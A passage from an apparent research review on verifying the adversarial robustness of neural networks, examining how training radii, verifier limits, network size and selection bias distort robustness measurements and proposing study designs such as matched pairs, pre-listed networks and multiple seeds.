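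The training radii make this comparison unfair. On MNIST, the team trained with 1/255 for IBP and 2/255 for PGD, then tested at radii from 0.01 to 0.1, all larger than both training radii. On CIFAR-10, they trained with 2/255 for IBP and 8/255 for PGD, then tested at radii up to 0.008, about 2/255. PGD's training radius was four times IBP's on CIFAR-10 but twice IBP's on MNIST. In earlier work, adversarially trained networks were easier to verify when trained with a larger radius, so the radius could explain much of PGD's lead on CIFAR-10.

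Some of the figures can't be verified accuracies in the usual sense. For IBP on MNIST, the reported value rises from 18% at a radius of 0.01 to 78% at 0.08. A proof at 0.08 also covers every smaller radius, so verified accuracy on the same network shouldn't rise with the radius. Random samples of 512 images can't explain a 60-point rise. On CIFAR-10, the reported value for the PGD network is 94% at 0.001. Verified accuracy can't exceed test accuracy, and even the much larger PGD-trained network in *CTBENCH* has a test accuracy of only 78.71% at the same training radius. The percentages may refer only to correctly classified images, or to whether the prediction stays the same.

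Deshmukh and colleagues suggest that intervals fail on CIFAR-10 because their width grows with the number of inputs times the radius. But that product is about 25 for CIFAR-10 (3,072 × 0.008) and about 63 for MNIST (784 × 0.08), so the intervals should be narrower on CIFAR-10. IBP also reaches 55.99% verified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 in *CTBENCH*, but on a far larger network than the team's networks, which have about 191,000 parameters, so we can't tell from that result what a fair version of the small experiment would find. The team acknowledge that they have not separated the effect of the number of inputs from that of image complexity, and propose Fashion-MNIST as a test.

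### Which MNIST conclusions depend on thresholding?

Conclusions about large radii are the most likely to depend on thresholding. Adversarially trained MNIST networks can have a mean critical ε of almost 0.3, and certified networks can be provably robust on more than 93% of images at that radius, with about 98.5% test accuracy. Such robustness is possible when black and white pixels stay far apart after the perturbation. Thresholding does not work as well on photographs with many intermediate shades, so these results are a poor guide to the radius a robust CIFAR-10 network can withstand or the accuracy it loses. The same probably applies to stability training, which lowered test accuracy by a fraction of a percentage point on MNIST at 0.1 and by ten percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

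Measurements of ordinary MNIST networks depend less on the images being nearly binary. Schott and colleagues' ordinary network had a median adversarial distance of only 0.08, so it had not learned to ignore changes as the rounded network does. But it was still trained on nearly binary images, so its robustness need not match that of a network trained on photographs.

Other conclusions don't depend on thresholding. Robust accuracy lies between verified accuracy and attack accuracy on any dataset, and a relaxation can rank two networks wrongly on CIFAR-10 as well as on MNIST. Adversarially trained networks were harder to verify than networks with certified training on all four of Croce and Hein's datasets. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* found that on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, robust accuracy on new images takes many more training examples than ordinary accuracy. The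 thresholding layer reduced the number of examples needed on MNIST, so the direction of the effect is more likely than its size to hold on other data.

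## Do results from small networks hold for larger ones?

Researchers can check whether an MNIST result holds for photographs by repeating the exact measurement on a small network trained on photographs. They can't check whether it holds for large networks this way, because exact verifiers stop finishing as networks grow. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that incomplete verifiers lose precision on deep networks. Most of what we know about the robustness of large networks therefore comes from attacks or relaxations, so an apparent difference between a large network and a small one may be due to the change of method.

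### How close do attacks come to the true minimum?

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, compared the distances found by an attack with the smallest possible distances on an MNIST network with three layers of 24 units and about 20,000 weights. They took ten test images and tried to make the network give each one all nine wrong labels in turn, for 90 cases. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which minimises the size of the change plus a penalty for not reaching the chosen label, first produced an adversarial example. The complete verifier Reluplex then searched for closer ones until it had found the smallest distance to within 0.001. The team repeated this on an adversarially trained version of the network.

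| Network | Cases finished | Attack distance | True minimum | Attack distance, unfinished cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 0.078 |
| Adversarially trained | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 0.29 |

The last column is calculated from Carlini and colleagues' averages for the finished cases and for all 90. In the finished cases, the true minimum was on average 11.6% below the attack's distance for both networks, and the team concluded that iterative attacks are close to optimal. But on the ordinary network, the attack's distances in the 52 unfinished cases were almost twice as long as in the finished ones, and Reluplex had shortened them by only about 2% on average before it ran out of time. The 11.6% therefore applies to the cases with the nearest adversarial examples, and the attack's error in the others is unknown.

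Some errors were also much larger than the average. In many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% below the smallest distance the attack found, because the gradient at first led away from the nearest adversarial example and the attack settled on a more distant one. The attack did better when it started slightly towards the true minimum, but an attacker needs the verifier's answer to find that direction, and starting from a random nearby point did not help much. If the attack did badly for one wrong label, it often did badly for other labels of the same image. For the digit 9 on the adversarially trained network, the true minimum was between 21% and 47% below the attack's distance.

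This clustering matters more on large networks, where nobody knows the true minimum. Researchers judge an attack on these networks by comparing it with other attacks, and they keep the strongest result. If the gradients lead all the attacks in the same wrong direction, their results will agree but miss the true minimum.

The effect of an attack's distance error on measured robust accuracy depends on how many images have their nearest adversarial example just within the radius being tested. Suppose an attack always finds an adversarial example when one exists, but the true minimum distance is 11.6% below the distance it reports. At a radius ε, it wrongly counts an image as robust only if the true minimum lies between 0.884ε and ε. At ε = 0.1, the error in accuracy is therefore the share of images whose true minimum lies between 0.088 and 0.1. That share can differ between networks, so the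 same distance error can produce an almost exact accuracy estimate on one network and a poor one on another.

That fits the results of Tjeng and colleagues on networks with 4,804 ReLUs, about 67 times as many as in the networks Carlini and colleagues used. PGD overstated robust accuracy by 0.27 percentage points at ε = 0.1 and by 9.76 points at ε = 0.4. The networks were trained differently and tested at different radii, so size alone cannot explain either figure.

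Above that size, proofs can only limit how far an attack's estimate of robustness is from the true value. In the 2025 verification results, these limits were wider for the larger networks. This is at least partly because the proofs get weaker as networks grow, so the wider limits don't show that the attacks get weaker too.

Attacks might still get weaker with size, because larger networks usually have more unstable units, which seem to make the worst image harder to find. But attacks appear to be nearly exact on one adversarially trained MNIST network with 10,000 units, so attacks can work well on networks without certified training. That network is still about a hundred times smaller than common ImageNet classifiers, for which nobody can compute the exact minimum.

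*Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) starts from the premise that exact verification is intractable in general, and notes that stronger attacks usually take more computation. AutoAttack includes untargeted versions of PGD, which accept any wrong label, and targeted versions, which try particular wrong labels. Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026), in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, describe the untargeted versions as fast but less effective, and the targeted ones as very effective but computationally demanding. Their own untargeted version is almost as strong as the targeted ones. Comparing attacks in this way can show that one was too weak, but it can't show that the strongest one finds perturbations close to the minimum size.

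Attack software can also overestimate the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Siedel, Gupta and Morozov (2024), in *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers*, tested attacks from a widely used toolbox and found many of them unsuitable for estimating this distance. The toolbox's PGD attacks keep going after the label changes and use the whole allowed radius, so for an image with an adversarial example at 0.03, an attack with a radius of 0.1 may report a distance near 0.1. Siedel and colleagues take small steps, stop at the first wrong label, run a second attack and keep the shorter distance. This gives a tighter upper bound on each image's critical ε, but the procedure does not show how close that bound is to the true value.

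They also tried to find a lower bound on the distance with CLEVER, which samples gradients around an image and estimates the steepest one. CLEVER scales to any classifier, but it gives a statistical estimate without a guarantee, and it fell short of their expectations.

### Does the critical ε shrink as networks grow?

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification*, wanted to reject suspicious images while a classifier is running. They noticed that a network usually tolerates larger changes to images it classifies correctly than to misclassified or adversarial ones. To check this, they trained many small networks and computed a robust radius for each image. In their results for fully connected ReLU networks on MNIST, robustness appears to fall steadily as the networks get larger. The parameter counts below follow from the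 layer sizes.

| Hidden layers × units | Parameters | Test accuracy | Mean radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 30 (three copies) | 25,720 | 95.82–96.55% | 0.0183–0.0227 |
| 3 × 50 | 44,860 | 96.80% | 0.0176 |
| 3 × 100 | 99,710 | 97.49% | 0.0162 |
| 4 × 100 | 109,810 | 97.37% | 0.0143 |
| 5 × 100 | 119,910 | 97.61% | 0.0127 |
| 5 × 200 | 319,810 | 97.70% | 0.0101 |

The radii in the table are lower bounds on the critical ε, not exact values. They come from an incomplete verifier, DeepZono, and each is an average over the first ten correctly classified test images. Liu and colleagues ran a complete verifier on only one network, the first of the three 3 × 30 copies, where each check took 11 seconds on average. They show those exact radii only in a graph. On a small convolutional network, several days of computation did not produce the exact radii.

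On the one network with both kinds of result, the incomplete verifier's radius was between 44% and 100% of the exact one, excluding images where it proved nothing. Whether the trend in the table is real depends on how this percentage changes with network size. The average verified radius is 0.0201 for the three copies of the smallest network, about twice the largest network's 0.0101. If the verifier recovered 80% of the true radius on the smallest networks and 40% on the largest, the true means would both be about 0.025 and there would be no trend.

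The table makes this explanation plausible. Going from 3 × 30 to 3 × 100 almost quadruples the number of parameters and lowers the mean radius by about 20%. Going from 3 × 100 to 5 × 100 adds only a fifth more parameters but lowers the radius by 22%. Depth therefore affects the radius much more than parameter count does, and incomplete verifiers lose precision as depth increases. Deeper networks might also actually be less robust, since each layer can amplify a change, and these results can't separate the two causes.

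Chance could also account for some of the differences. The three copies of the 3 × 30 design differ by up to 24%, about as much as the change from 30 to 100 units per layer. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole trend, because the decline also appears in networks that use tanh instead of ReLU, where the mean falls from 0.0081 for the smallest design to 0.0028 for the largest. But the tanh results come from the same incomplete verifier, so they share its main weakness.

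The nearly exact measurements by Bosman and colleagues don't support a steady decline in robustness as networks grow. Of their twelve ordinary MNIST networks, the most robust was relu_4_1024, which, judging by its name, has layers of 1,024 units. Nine of the others have layers of 256 units or fewer. One wide network isn't enough to show that robustness grows with size, especially since the twelve may also differ in their training.

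These measurements also suggest that MNIST networks have no typical critical ε that a small one could reveal. Bosman and colleagues' two ordinary convolutional networks each had a mean critical ε more than four times that of their least robust fully connected network. But a convolutional network that Croce and Hein trained in the ordinary way was robust on at most 11.5% of images at ε = 0.1. The differences between designs and training runs are larger than any effect of size in the table, so a careful study of size would have to keep the rest of the design and training fixed.

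### When the proof method changes with the size

Croce and Hein's comparison of network sizes shows that a change of method can easily look like a loss of robustness. They developed MMR-Universal, a form of MMR training that covers both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes. They trained the small convolutional design on four datasets, then repeated the training on a larger design from earlier work.

For the small networks, they used two proof methods against ℓ∞ changes: the linear relaxation of Wong and Kolter and the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. The mixed-integer verifier took too long on the larger networks, so they used only the linear relaxation there. For ℓ1 and ℓ2 changes, they used only the linear relaxation at both sizes. The table gives accuracies on 1,000 images per dataset, converted from error rates. The ℓ∞ columns show lower and upper bounds on robust accuracy, and the other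 columns show verified accuracy for the small and the larger network.

| Dataset | ℓ∞ range, small | ℓ∞ range, larger | ℓ1 verified, small / larger | ℓ2 verified, small / larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 87.6% | 51.2–91.2% | 79.2% / 88.8% | 89.6% / 93.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 55.7–56.5% | 35.6–56.4% | 47.6% / 52.4% | 62.6% / 65.8% |
| GTSRB | 53.0% | 41.7–52.5% | 48.5% / 45.2% | 65.4% / 63.1% |
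| CIFAR-10 | 36.2% | 30.4–42.9% | 36.6% / 36.7% | 46.4% / 51.1% |

Verified accuracy against ℓ∞ changes is lower for the larger network on every dataset, by 36 points on MNIST and 6 on CIFAR-10. But where the proof method stayed the same, the larger network did as well or better on three of the four datasets, and its verified accuracy against ℓ1 changes on MNIST is almost ten points higher. The lower ℓ∞ figures therefore come mostly from dropping the exact solver, as Croce and Hein point out, and don't show that the larger network is less robust.

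On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the small network's exact robust accuracy lies inside the larger network's range, so either could be more robust. On Fashion-MNIST, the larger network could lead by at most 0.7 points. The comparison is definite only on GTSRB, where the small network is robust on 53.0% of the images and the larger one on at most 52.5%. The larger network also does worse there on the other two kinds of change, which suggests that it really is less robust, but the small network's guaranteed lead of five images could easily disappear with another random seed.

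Comparing against the linear relaxation at both sizes would be fairer. Croce and Hein report its result for the small networks, but only as curves over training.

### Does adversarial training help more in larger networks?

The exact evidence that adversarial training works comes from very small networks. Carlini and colleagues compared the ordinary and adversarially trained versions of their 72-unit network on the 35 cases that Reluplex finished for both. Adversarial training raised the mean distance to the nearest adversarial example from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. Because these distances are exact, no future attack can reverse the result for those cases. In 7 of the 35 cases, however, the nearest adversarial example was closer for the adversarially trained network, by an average of 12.8%.

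Using only the cases that finished probably exaggerated the factor. The averages for all 90 cases imply that the mean best known distance in the other 55 rose from about 0.075 to 0.227, a factor of three. Most of those distances are only upper bounds for one or both networks, so the true factor for these cases could be higher or lower.

Carlini and colleagues argue that a defence that fails on a large dataset will probably also fail on a small one, where a verifier can expose it. If that were reliable, success on MNIST would be good evidence of success elsewhere. However, an MNIST network can gain robustness by thresholding its pixels, which works far less well on photographs. A defence that an exact check breaks on a small network therefore deserves little trust on a large one, but one that passes still needs testing at full size. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't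 guarantee the defence works at larger scale.

The evidence about larger networks comes from attacks. Mądry and colleagues found that very small MNIST networks learned with ordinary training, but gave every image the same label when trained on PGD examples. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, making an adversarially trained residual network ten times as wide raised its accuracy under attack from 43.7% to 45.8% and its test accuracy from 79.4% to 87.3%. But the wider network kept a smaller share of its correct classifications under attack, 52% compared with 55%. The 2.1-point gain under attack is also smaller than PGD's error on some networks whose robustness has been measured exactly, so it doesn't establish that the wider network is more robust.

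The increase is clearer on ImageNet. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues released adversarially trained networks of several sizes with *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020). RobustBench, a public leaderboard that runs AutoAttack on submitted networks, lists their accuracy under attack at 4/255 as about 25% for ResNet-18 (12 million parameters), 35% for ResNet-50 (26 million) and 38% for a wider ResNet-50 (69 million). Test accuracy also rose, from 53% to 64% and then 68%. The share of correctly classified images that survived the attack rose from 48% to 55% and then hardly changed. In these networks, too, much of the benefit of size comes from classifying more images correctly before any attack.

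By 2024, CIFAR-10 networks were far more robust than those of 2017. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues reached about 74% accuracy under AutoAttack at radius 8/255. They varied network size, the amount of training data and the quality of synthetic training images, and fitted curves that predict accuracy from all three. The curves flatten at around 90%. In a small test, people classified only about 90% of the attacked images correctly, apparently because some changes at this radius alter what the picture shows. The gains since 2017 therefore reflect more data and better training as well as larger networks, and the radius limits how high accuracy can go.

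Attack accuracy can be trusted almost completely for ordinary networks, because it is near zero at these radii and robust accuracy can't be higher. The uncertainty concerns adversarially trained networks. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, proofs show that an adversarially trained network with 2 million parameters is robust on at least 51.5% of the images tested, while Croce and Hein's ordinary network is robust on at most 11.4%. The two networks have different designs, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 40 points. So adversarial training works on networks about a hundred times larger than the one Carlini and colleagues checked. Whether its benefit keeps growing beyond that size depends on whether attacks stay equally reliable.

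Language models are a looser comparison, because an attacker changes text instead of pixel values and there is no ε to measure. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) attacked models of many sizes in *Effects of Scale on Language Model Robustness*. As with image classifiers, larger models were not consistently more robust without adversarial training. During adversarial training, larger models needed fewer adversarial examples to improve, but more computation. Attackers who used more computation succeeded more often against models of every kind.

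### A theoretical link between size and smoothness

There is a mathematical reason to expect that small networks could be less robust than large ones. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, studied how smooth a network can be if it fits its training data very closely. They measured smoothness with the Lipschitz constant $L$, the largest ratio between a change in the network's output and the change in the input that causes it, with distances measured in ℓ2. A small $L$ means that no small change to the input can move the output far. For $n$ training examples with $d$ input values each and a network with $p$ parameters, they proved that

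$$L \;\gtrsim\; \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. To have a Lipschitz constant of around 1, a network therefore needs about $nd$ parameters, although about $n$ can be enough just to fit the labels.

The bound assumes that the labels contain random noise, which cannot be predicted from the input, and that the network fits the training labels more closely than this noise allows, so it has memorised some of the noise. It also assumes that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, a condition under which any smooth function takes nearly the same value on most of the data. Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere satisfy this condition, as do mixtures of such distributions. Finally, the parameters must not be enormous, and a slight change to them must change the outputs only slightly.

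The proof starts with one fixed function with Lipschitz constant $L$. Isoperimetry limits its typical variation over the data to about $L/\sqrt{d}$, so its probability of matching random label noise on $n$ examples is about $e^{-nd/L^2}$, again ignoring constants. A network with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^{p}$ meaningfully different functions. For one of them to match the noise, $p$ must be at least about $nd/L^2$, and rearranging this gives the bound. A smoother function is less likely to match the noise, so the network needs more parameters to include one that does.

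MNIST has 60,000 training images with 784 pixels each, so $nd$ is about $4.7 \times 10^7$. The bound is $\sqrt{470}$, or about 22, for a network with $10^5$ parameters, and $\sqrt{4.7}$, or about 2.2, for one with $10^7$. If the assumptions held, the smaller network would have to be at least ten times as steep somewhere as the minimum required of the larger one. The small fully connected networks of Liu and colleagues and the convolutional networks in many exact studies have between $10^4$ and $10^6$ parameters, so their bounds are near the higher end of this range.

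However, these numbers can't be used to predict critical ε. The bound applies to the steepest slope anywhere, while the critical ε of an image depends on the slopes near that image and on how far the correct label's score is ahead of the others. Slopes measured in ℓ2 distance also don't determine robustness to ℓ∞ changes. The figures depend on the scale of the inputs and on how many dimensions the data vary in. If handwritten digits varied in only about 15 independent ways, $nd$ would be 900,000 and the bounds would fall to 3 and 0.3.

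The exact results on MNIST also show that a small network can be robust. The convolutional design with 4,804 ReLUs has about 166,000 parameters, under 1% of $nd$, but its robust accuracy at ε = 0.1 can exceed 95%. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because MNIST labels contain little noise and a network can classify nearly all the digits correctly without memorising any. The bound matters more for data with many unpredictable labels and for networks trained until they fit all of them.

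The theorem also gives a lower limit, so extra parameters allow a smoother network but don't guarantee one. Ordinary ImageNet classifiers have tens of millions of parameters, yet attacks with a radius of 4/255 still make them misclassify almost every image.

In this theory, a network is small or large only relative to its training data. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images ($n$), each with 150,528 input values ($d$) at the usual resolution, so $nd$ is about $1.9 \times 10^{11}$. A ResNet-50 with 26 million parameters ($p$) has a bound of about 87, compared with 17 for the MNIST design with 166,000 parameters, so the ImageNet network is the smaller of the two relative to its data. The comparison is rough, because photographs vary along far fewer dimensions than they have pixels. Still, a study of the effect of size should vary the number of parameters while keeping the dataset fixed,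 since moving from a verified MNIST network to an ImageNet classifier changes $n$, $d$ and $p$ at once.

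## When is the restriction harmless, and how can studies reduce its effect?

Choosing only networks that a verifier can handle does no harm if the conclusion covers only those networks, for example when a device has no room for a larger one.

### Networks that have to be small

The standard example of a harmless restriction to small networks is ACAS Xu, which advises drones how to avoid other aircraft. Its rules fill a table of more than 2 gigabytes, but current aircraft computers have only hundreds of megabytes of memory, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026). The 45 networks that Katz and colleagues checked in 2017 approximate the table in less than 3 megabytes. Some of the original checks ran for days or never finished, but by 2025 the winning tool in the verification competition completed all 186 checks, with a limit of 116 seconds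 each. Verifiers can handle all 45 networks, so a conclusion about them has no selection error.

However, the system in operation still uses the tables, according to *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026). *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) had concluded from simulations that networks could replace the table without loss of performance. Boniol and colleagues compared five of the 45 networks with the tables. The networks matched the tables' advice in 92% to 99% of the states where the tables advise no action, but in only 57% to 70% of the states where the tables advise a turn. A different turn isn't necessarily dangerous, but the system exists to give advice in those states. Boniol and colleagues propose compressing the tables without any error instead, so networks may never replace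 them.

A proof can also cover the right network but the wrong property. The properties from 2017 concern a single output, for example that the network advises a turn if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Whether the aircraft collide depends on a sequence of outputs and on how the aircraft move after each one. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backwards from collisions to find flight paths that lead to them. They rounded positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks, so they could check every rounded state by running the networks on it.

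Within about a minute, Bak and Tran found paths that end in a near collision, and the original networks failed on them too, even with perfect sensors and an intruder flying straight at constant speed. On one path, the drone was already moving clear when the system turned it back towards the intruder. Bak and Tran also proved that the version with rounding is safe when the drone flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, but this proof does not cover the original networks.

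Rounding the inputs also removes the limit on network size, because running a network on a fixed list of inputs is fast however many ReLUs it has. Christensen and colleagues do this for two simplified collision-avoidance systems. They run a network on every point of a grid and store the correct advice for each point where the network is wrong. The system checks this small table first and runs the network only if it finds no entry, so its advice is correct on the whole grid. This guarantee applies in real flight only if the system rounds its measurements to the grid. The method suits systems with few inputs, because each extra input multiplies the number of grid points. The two systems are proofs of concept, and the full ACAS X systems have up to 10,000 times as many states.

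### Networks that developers train for verification and then use

Training for verifiability changes a network, so the results mislead anyone who wants to know about the unchanged network. A developer who ships the changed network can still rely on them, because the verified accuracy is a lower bound on that network's robust accuracy, at least on the tested images.

The proof doesn't show that the developer chose the best network to ship. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the certified network of Melis and colleagues had 20 points lower test accuracy than its adversarially trained teacher, and it may also have been less robust. The guarantee may be worth that loss in some products but not in others. The proof also doesn't show that the training method works in general, since another random seed might give a much less robust network.

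The proof must also cover the program that runs on the device. In an extreme case, *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) takes an MNIST network on which Tjeng and colleagues had tested their verifier and adds hidden components that react to rounding errors. One altered network classifies 98.11% of test images correctly when the computer uses 64-bit numbers, but only 0.11% with 32-bit numbers. Another does the reverse. Leading verifiers did not account for all the ways a computer might run such networks. Someone has to build these networks deliberately, and rounding changes an ordinary network far less. Still, a developer who verifies a network at one precision and ships it at another has not verified the program that users run.

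### Counterexamples to general claims

A single exception, in a network of any size, refutes a claim about all networks. For example, the three small MNIST networks of Dathathri and colleagues refute the claim that the network with the higher verified accuracy is always more robust. This refutation needed both a proof that one network is robust on many images and an attack that succeeds on another. An attack alone is enough to refute the claim that a network is robust on a particular image.

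One exception doesn't show how often the claim fails, so verified accuracy could still rank most pairs of networks correctly. The exception must also be among the networks that the claim covers, so a small network can't be a counterexample to a claim about networks with more than 100 million parameters. Similarly, the collisions that Bak and Tran found refute the claim that the ACAS Xu networks always keep aircraft apart, but not the claim that the networks perform as well as the table, because the table might fail on the same paths.

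Refuting a statistical pattern takes more than one exception. A test at the 5% level can reject a correct curve about one time in twenty, so a single rejection of the log-normal curve would have been weak evidence against it. Bosman and colleagues found several rejections on different networks, which are much harder to explain by chance.

### Attacks that miss known adversarial examples

Suppose a verifier proves that the nearest adversarial example to an image is at a distance of 0.03, and an attack reports 0.05. The attack has failed to find the nearest example for that image, and this conclusion needs no assumption about larger networks.

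Such failures can affect which networks are selected for use. *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (2024) describes a method for choosing among small networks trained for control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. The method trains several networks for the same task, searches for inputs on which they disagree, and discards the networks that disagree most with the others. When a verifier did the search, only networks that performed the task successfully remained. Gradient attacks sometimes missed the largest disagreement, so some unsuccessful networks remained too.

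Random testing can miss failures in the same way. Bak and Tran simulated 150 million random encounters between aircraft that started at different heights. In all the near collisions in these simulations, the drone was flying at 343 feet per second or less, but their backward search had found one at 964 feet per second.

An attack that finds every known minimum on small networks may still fail on large ones, and an attack that fails on a small network may only need more steps or better settings. Where the minima are unknown, *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) takes the smallest successful change that any attack in a pool found for each image, and measures each attack against the resulting curve. Some attacks needed only 100 to 200 of their 1,000 allowed queries, because searching longer rarely found a smaller change. Researchers could run the same pool on small networks with known minima to see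 how far its curve is from the one those minima give.

### List the networks before verifying any of them

Most studies do aim at conclusions about networks beyond the measured ones. Their first protection against selection bias is to decide what to measure before anyone knows which networks the verifier can finish. A team could proceed as follows:

1. Define the population, such as all image classifiers in a public collection, and list the networks to test. Fix the images, the radius, the verifier's settings and the time limit.
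2. Attack every network on the list, including those that the verifier can't load.
3. Run the verifier. For each network, report how many images it proved robust, how many it found counterexamples for, and how many it left undecided. Separate timeouts, memory errors and unsupported layers.
4. Give a range for the average over the whole list, not only the average of the networks that finished.

Bosman and colleagues (2025) followed part of this plan by reporting the networks they dropped and the runs that failed. The verification competition also has a useful rule, described by Kaulen and colleagues, that teams must fix their tools' settings before the organisers publish the final test sets. One of its benchmarks draws its tasks from a pool of 240 randomly generated lattice-shaped networks. A fixed procedure decides how many fit into the six-hour limit, so the designers can't leave out a network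 for being hard.

The range in the last step takes only simple arithmetic. In this example, all the numbers are invented. A team lists ten networks, and the verifier finishes on six, which have a mean robust accuracy of 0.90. For the other four, the verifier proves an average of 40% of the images robust before time runs out, and 80% of the images survive an attack. The mean robust accuracy of these four is therefore between 0.40 and 0.80. For all ten networks, the mean is at least

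$$\frac{6 \times 0.90 + 4 \times 0.40}{10} = 0.70$$

and at most

$$\frac{6 \times 0.90 + 4 \times 0.80}{10} = 0.86.$$

The 0.90 from the six measured networks is 0.04 to 0.20 higher than the mean of all ten, although the team doesn't know the exact robust accuracy of the other four.

In general, if the verifier finishes on a share $p$ of the networks, with mean $m$, and the mean of the others is between $L$ and $U$, then

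$$pm + (1-p)L \;\le\; \text{mean of all} \;\le\; pm + (1-p)U.$$

Without the attack and the partial proofs, the team would know only that $L = 0$ and $U = 1$. The range would then be 0.54 to 0.94, which includes 0.90, so the team couldn't tell whether its figure was too high.

The width of the range is $(1-p)(U-L)$, or 0.16 in the example. A stronger attack, more time for proofs or a finished measurement of one more network would narrow it. A weak attack makes $U$ too high, but the range still contains the true mean. The range may not contain it if the team replaces the proofs with a statistical estimate, such as the CLEVER score that Siedel and colleagues tried.

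The range applies to the ten networks and the images tested. If the ten are a random sample from a larger population, the team must also allow for the chance that another sample would give a different mean.

### Train matched pairs

Listing the networks doesn't help if the team has changed them all to suit the verifier. To measure the effect of the change, the team can train two copies of each network with the same design, data, random seed and tuning effort, and apply the verifiability constraint to only one. The team then runs the same attack and verifier on both and reports test accuracy, attack accuracy and verified accuracy for each. It can also tune the copies to similar test accuracy, so that a loss of accuracy does not hide a gain in robustness.

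Subtracting the two ranges of robust accuracy gives a range for the effect. For the CIFAR-10 pair of Xiao and colleagues at 8/255, the stability loss could have lowered robust accuracy by as much as 11.0 points or raised it by as much as 15.7. This range is too wide to tell whether the constraint helped, but verified accuracy alone would have suggested a gain of 13 points.

Melis and colleagues (2026) followed much of this design with their teachers and students, but ran the verifier on only ten images per teacher. Baninajjar and colleagues compared original and sparse networks for six MNIST network designs. At one radius, an incomplete verifier proved 22.5% of the images robust for the smallest original network and 75.5% for its sparse version. Without an upper bound on the original network's robustness, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from greater robustness and how much from the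 sparse network being easier to verify.

One of the two vision transformers in the 2025 competition was trained with an interval loss and the other wasn't. They also differ in the number of layers, the size of the image patches and the training radius, so comparing their robustness couldn't isolate the effect of the interval loss. A matched pair would have to avoid these other differences, but the designers chose the transformers to test verifiers, which doesn't require a matched pair.

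### Vary the size and the strength of the constraint

A single pair gives the effect of one constraint at one size. To see whether the effect changes, a team can fix the dataset, radius and training method, then repeatedly double the number of units. At each size, it trains networks with several strengths of the constraint, including zero, and reports a range. It continues until the verifier leaves too many images undecided, say more than 10%. Beyond that point, it can still report attack accuracy and whatever the verifier can prove.

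Christensen and colleagues (2026) vary the architecture in this systematic way, whereas earlier work on the same problem had mostly reused one architecture. They changed the number and width of the hidden layers, the activation function (ReLU and two alternatives) and the way the network encodes its output. Networks with three to five hidden layers of about 50 to 100 units gave the best balance between network size and correction table size. The study measured memory use, not robustness to small input changes, but the same method can be applied to robustness. Because they ran each network on a grid, no verifier's time limit restricted the range of networks they could test.

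A study of image classifiers will reach that limit. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that robust accuracy is 0.60, 0.64 and 0.68 at three sizes, each twice the previous one. A straight line through these points predicts 0.88 after five more doublings, but it must fail eventually because it predicts an impossible accuracy above 1 after nine. A curve that stays flat after the third point fits the data equally well. Exact measurement removes the error from the three points, but it can't show which curve is right, because the curves differ only for networks that nobody has measured. Any prediction for those networks needs an assumption about how the trend continues.

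Attacks on larger networks can test that assumption. If the line predicts 88% robust accuracy for a network and an attack leaves only 80% of images correctly classified, the line is wrong. If the attack leaves 95% and the verifier proves that 30% are robust, the line could be right, but so could many other curves.

The attack may also become less reliable as networks grow, which would look like a gain in robustness. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) criticises earlier comparisons of network sizes that used PGD without checking whether the attack had failed for a known reason, such as poor settings or unhelpful gradients. It tests for such failures and also uses AutoAttack. An attack that passes these tests could still miss some adversarial examples.

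Extrapolating to a weaker constraint has the same difficulty. An ordinary network has a constraint of zero, and the verifier often fails to finish even on networks with a constraint somewhat above that. In the TinyImageNet experiment of Melis and colleagues, the gap between the two bounds widened as the networks became more like ordinary ones.

### Train several seeds and give intervals

The team should fix the seeds in advance, train a network with each, and report every result. Le and Cao (2026) used ten seeds, numbered 10 to 100 in steps of ten, which leaves little room for picking good ones afterwards. They also reported standard deviations, so a reader can calculate a 95% interval for the mean. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the interval extends about $2.26/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.7$ standard deviations on each side of the mean.

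On the Mars frost images at a radius of 0.0006, mean verified accuracy was 62.1% with a standard deviation of 5.9 points, which gives an interval of 57.9% to 66.3%. On MNIST at 0.007, the mean was 54.3% with a standard deviation of 28.9 points, which gives an interval of 33.6% to 75.0%. To cover robust accuracy as well, the team would need to attack each network and report one interval for the lower bound and another for the upper bound.

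The same calculation gives the number of seeds a comparison needs. If two training methods are each run with ten seeds and each have a standard deviation of 5.9 points, the margin of error for the difference between their means is about 5.5 points. The smallest improvement in Le and Cao's survey of eleven papers was 2.04 points. Reducing the margin to that size would take about 65 seeds per method. Networks with certified training may need fewer, but a team has to train several of them to find out.

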